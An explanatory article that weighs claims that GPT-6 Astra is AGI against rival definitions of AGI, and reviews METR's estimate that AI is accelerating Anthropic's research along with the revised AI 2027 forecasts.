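OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also wrote within days of the release that AGI had arrived. But ARC Prize, whose games Astra had almost completed, declined to call the model AGI, and the AGI Society, an association of researchers, found that the field has no generally accepted test for AGI.

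Researchers disagree partly about what "AGI" means, which no experiment can settle, and partly about abilities that nobody has measured yet. Among those who agree that AGI isn't here, some expect it in 2027 and others doubt that current methods can ever produce it.

### The claims and who made them

Brockman's claim was vaguer than the headlines. 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型* summarises an interview, recorded before the release, in which Brockman thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also said that for him personally, "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither he nor Huang gave a definition or a test.

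Huang and Brockman both benefit if people believe them. OpenAI sells Astra, which it trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. This was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. These interests don't make the claim false, but they matter a lot when AGI is left undefined, because other people can't check the claim and have to rely on the speaker's judgment. Brockman's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

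ARC Prize also has a stake, since it exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI. Still, it published Astra's near-perfect score, and it had said when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. An eight-year-old can put a shirt in a washing machine, and Astra's successor never managed to do that using a simulated humanoid. But many definitions of AGI leave out physical skills, so Walsh could be right without refuting Brockman.

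### Rival definitions

According to Todd in *Do we already have AGI?*, the term came into use around 2007 to contrast with narrow AI, such as a chess program. Some people still use it that way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and skill as separate, so the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is narrow despite being superhuman. By this definition, AGI existed several years before the announcements of September 2026.

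Most other definitions also require human-level skill, and they differ over which humans and which tasks. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading general systems by how they compare with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
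- Expert: at least as good as the top 10%
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the top 1%
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Levels of AGI" grades autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from tool to agent. A system could therefore be an expert AGI while people still used it only as a tool.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy, so a system that waited for instructions at every step wouldn't qualify, however brilliant it was. "Most" is ambiguous because it could be measured by wages or by hours worked. Suppose desk jobs earn 60% of a country's wages but take up 40% of its working hours. An AI that did every desk job better than people, but no other work, would meet the definition only if OpenAI counted wages. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University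 of Sydney, objects that labour markets and regulation determine what counts as valuable, and asks why economic value should define general intelligence at all.

ARC Prize instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Efficiency depends on what one measures. Astra needed fewer moves than people on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, but the human players almost certainly used far less energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's run cost about $315 per game. Astra's price covers much more than electricity, so these figures overstate the difference in energy use, but the gap is enormous. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach made a related complaint about training, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet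 first.

Hendrycks and colleagues count storing new long-term memories as one of ten equally weighted abilities, so a system that can't do it can score at most 90%. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard notes and long context windows as workarounds that hide the missing ability rather than supply it. Todd, by contrast, expected a harness to raise a model's score, especially for memory.

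In late 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. Roughly, an AI has to:

1. follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions
2. do much the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up
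4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
7. write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
8. write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms
9. make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms
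10. translate any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that succeeded at the other seven would still need to do at least one thing that hardly any human can do. This is a much higher standard than matching an ordinary person.

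### The definitions applied to GPT-6 Astra

The table uses GPT-6 Astra because the September claims were about it. In the results AGI Society collected, the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests office work in simulated companies.

| Definition | Evidence about GPT-6 Astra | Is it AGI? | What the verdict depends on |
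|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Does many things nobody directly trained it to do | Yes, as earlier models were | The definition |
| DeepMind, competent level | Excellent at mathematics and strong at code, but untested on many other tasks | Unsettled, though at least emerging | Missing evidence |
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench, and Epoch would have revised or rejected all its work | Apparently not | Evidence from a few kinds of work |
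| ARC Prize | Learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people | Not shown | Missing evidence, and the meaning of "efficiently" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score, and its weights stay fixed during use | No, unless notes count as memory | The definition |
| Marcus and Brundage | Some evidence on new games and on formal proofs | Not shown | Missing evidence |

Agüera y Arcas and Hendrycks disagree about whether an AGI needs a lasting memory, so they could agree on every fact about Astra and still reach opposite verdicts on whether it is an AGI. Both could accept that Astra handles tasks it wasn't trained for and that its weights stay the same while people use it.

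More testing could change the verdict in other rows. Researchers could place Astra on DeepMind's scale by comparing it with skilled adults on a few hundred varied tasks, and judges could score it on several of Marcus and Brundage's tasks by giving it new films and novels. Even then, they would have to decide what counts as one system. For example, shortly after the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what several systems did together.

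People who think AGI is already here sometimes reply that the raw intelligence exists and only needs the right program around it. Todd answers that if nobody has built that program, nobody has built AGI. He wrote this before Astra, and the ARC-AGI-3 results have weakened his answer, because the missing program there turned out to be two ordinary memory settings. His example that leading models couldn't finish a Pokémon game is also out of date, since GPT-5.6 Sol had finished one by July.

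Todd's reason for drawing the line at human level has held up better. AI that can do less than people can makes workers more productive, as earlier technologies did, whereas AI that can do nearly everything adds to the workforce and could lead to explosive economic growth. If people call present systems AGI, they may conclude that AGI changes little. Todd would rather discuss specific milestones, such as AI that can automate AI research, which could come before AI can do most other jobs and would affect how soon everything else follows.

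### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best outside evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

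The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

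METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it thinks other factors influenced the initial rise in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks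 too.

METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic had commercial reasons to look fast because it was preparing to go public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just urged the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes it awkward for his company to keep going.

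A sceptic could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and that progress before and after it was no faster than usual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone allow this reading, but that it fails once one includes Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

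Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose computing power contributes c to the yearly rate of progress and better methods contribute m. If the total doubles while c stays the same, methods must improve x times as fast, where

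c + x·m = 2(c + m), so x = 2 + c/m.

x is 2.5 if computing power contributed half as much as methods, and 3 if it contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of the work. To make progress 2 to 3 times as fast with the same computing power, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI would have to multiply the work by 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

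The result depends heavily on the assumption that researchers' work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work mattered twice as much, multiplying it by 2.8 to 5.2 would be enough, before allowing for harder ideas. The staff reports are weak support because people judge their own speed badly. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. Tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

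Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might reach this threshold imminently. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that it already has. That seems right if the whole doubling counts, but counting only AI's share gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times, just short of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) similarly finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

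Anthropic may also be unusual. Google, as mentioned earlier, found no significant acceleration of its own research process as a whole.

### Forecasts that keep moving

Such measurements can strongly affect expectations, as they did at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

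Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable trends were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July.

Their other forecasts moved the opposite way. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, a large change in an assumption that nobody can measure. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for alternatives to time horizons,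 partly because it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to replacing all programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

METR's assessment then changed their minds within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, forecast two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down much:

- A superhuman AI researcher, good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now expect this in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%.
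- An AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The second milestone would satisfy OpenAI's definition of AGI or come very close.

They start from METR's two main estimates, that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. If these are right, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman researcher would arrive. The earliest median, February 2027, came from keeping their old model but using only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The latest, mid-2028, came from extending the trend in workers' own reports of how much AI helps them.

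A forecast that moves this far because of one report depends heavily on that report being right. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 times. In that case, AI would account for a factor of about 1.24, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. The new evidence would then be no reason to expect a superhuman researcher so soon. The forecasters also want companies to pause, so an early date supports their case, although they did publish the finding that progress had been slower than in their scenario.

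These forecasts differ greatly from what most AI researchers seemed to think in early 2025. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76% of respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. LeCun similarly objects that language models can't predict the physical consequences of actions. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because respondents were judging systems built before developers had scaled up reinforcement learning on long tasks.

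The survey question was also about methods, not dates, so a researcher could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected a new idea to lead to AGI by 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect AIs that do research to find such ideas faster than people do, so the survey respondents and the forecast could both be right.

### What evidence would change their minds?

Lifland and colleagues ask readers to correct their modelling, and their results show that the most important measurement would be how quickly AI's effect on the pace of progress is growing. When they also assumed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, their forecast date for a superhuman researcher moved later, because the speed-up then appeared to be growing more slowly. A second assessment at Anthropic next spring could therefore be very informative. If the factor were still about 1.7, the acceleration would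 not be compounding as they expect, whereas a factor of 3 would be strong evidence that it was.

METR says its estimate would be too high if the years before October 2025 were unusually slow, or if causes other than AI explain more of the change. It would be too low if full automation is closer than the data suggest. Anthropic could let outsiders weigh these possibilities by releasing some of the redacted evidence once it no longer helps competitors.

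Among those who think AGI hasn't arrived, Marcus has proposed the most specific test, which requires AI to complete eight of the ten tasks. François Chollet of ARC Prize wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 had such tasks when it launched, but within six months Astra had almost completed it with the right memory settings. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Open-ended innovation is also hard for ordinary people, so a test of it would set a higher standard than the one Chollet described.

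Brockman and Huang haven't named any result that would show they were wrong, but OpenAI's charter provides one. By the charter's definition, OpenAI would not have reached AGI if companies could use Astra or its successors for most kinds of work and still preferred to pay more for people to do it.
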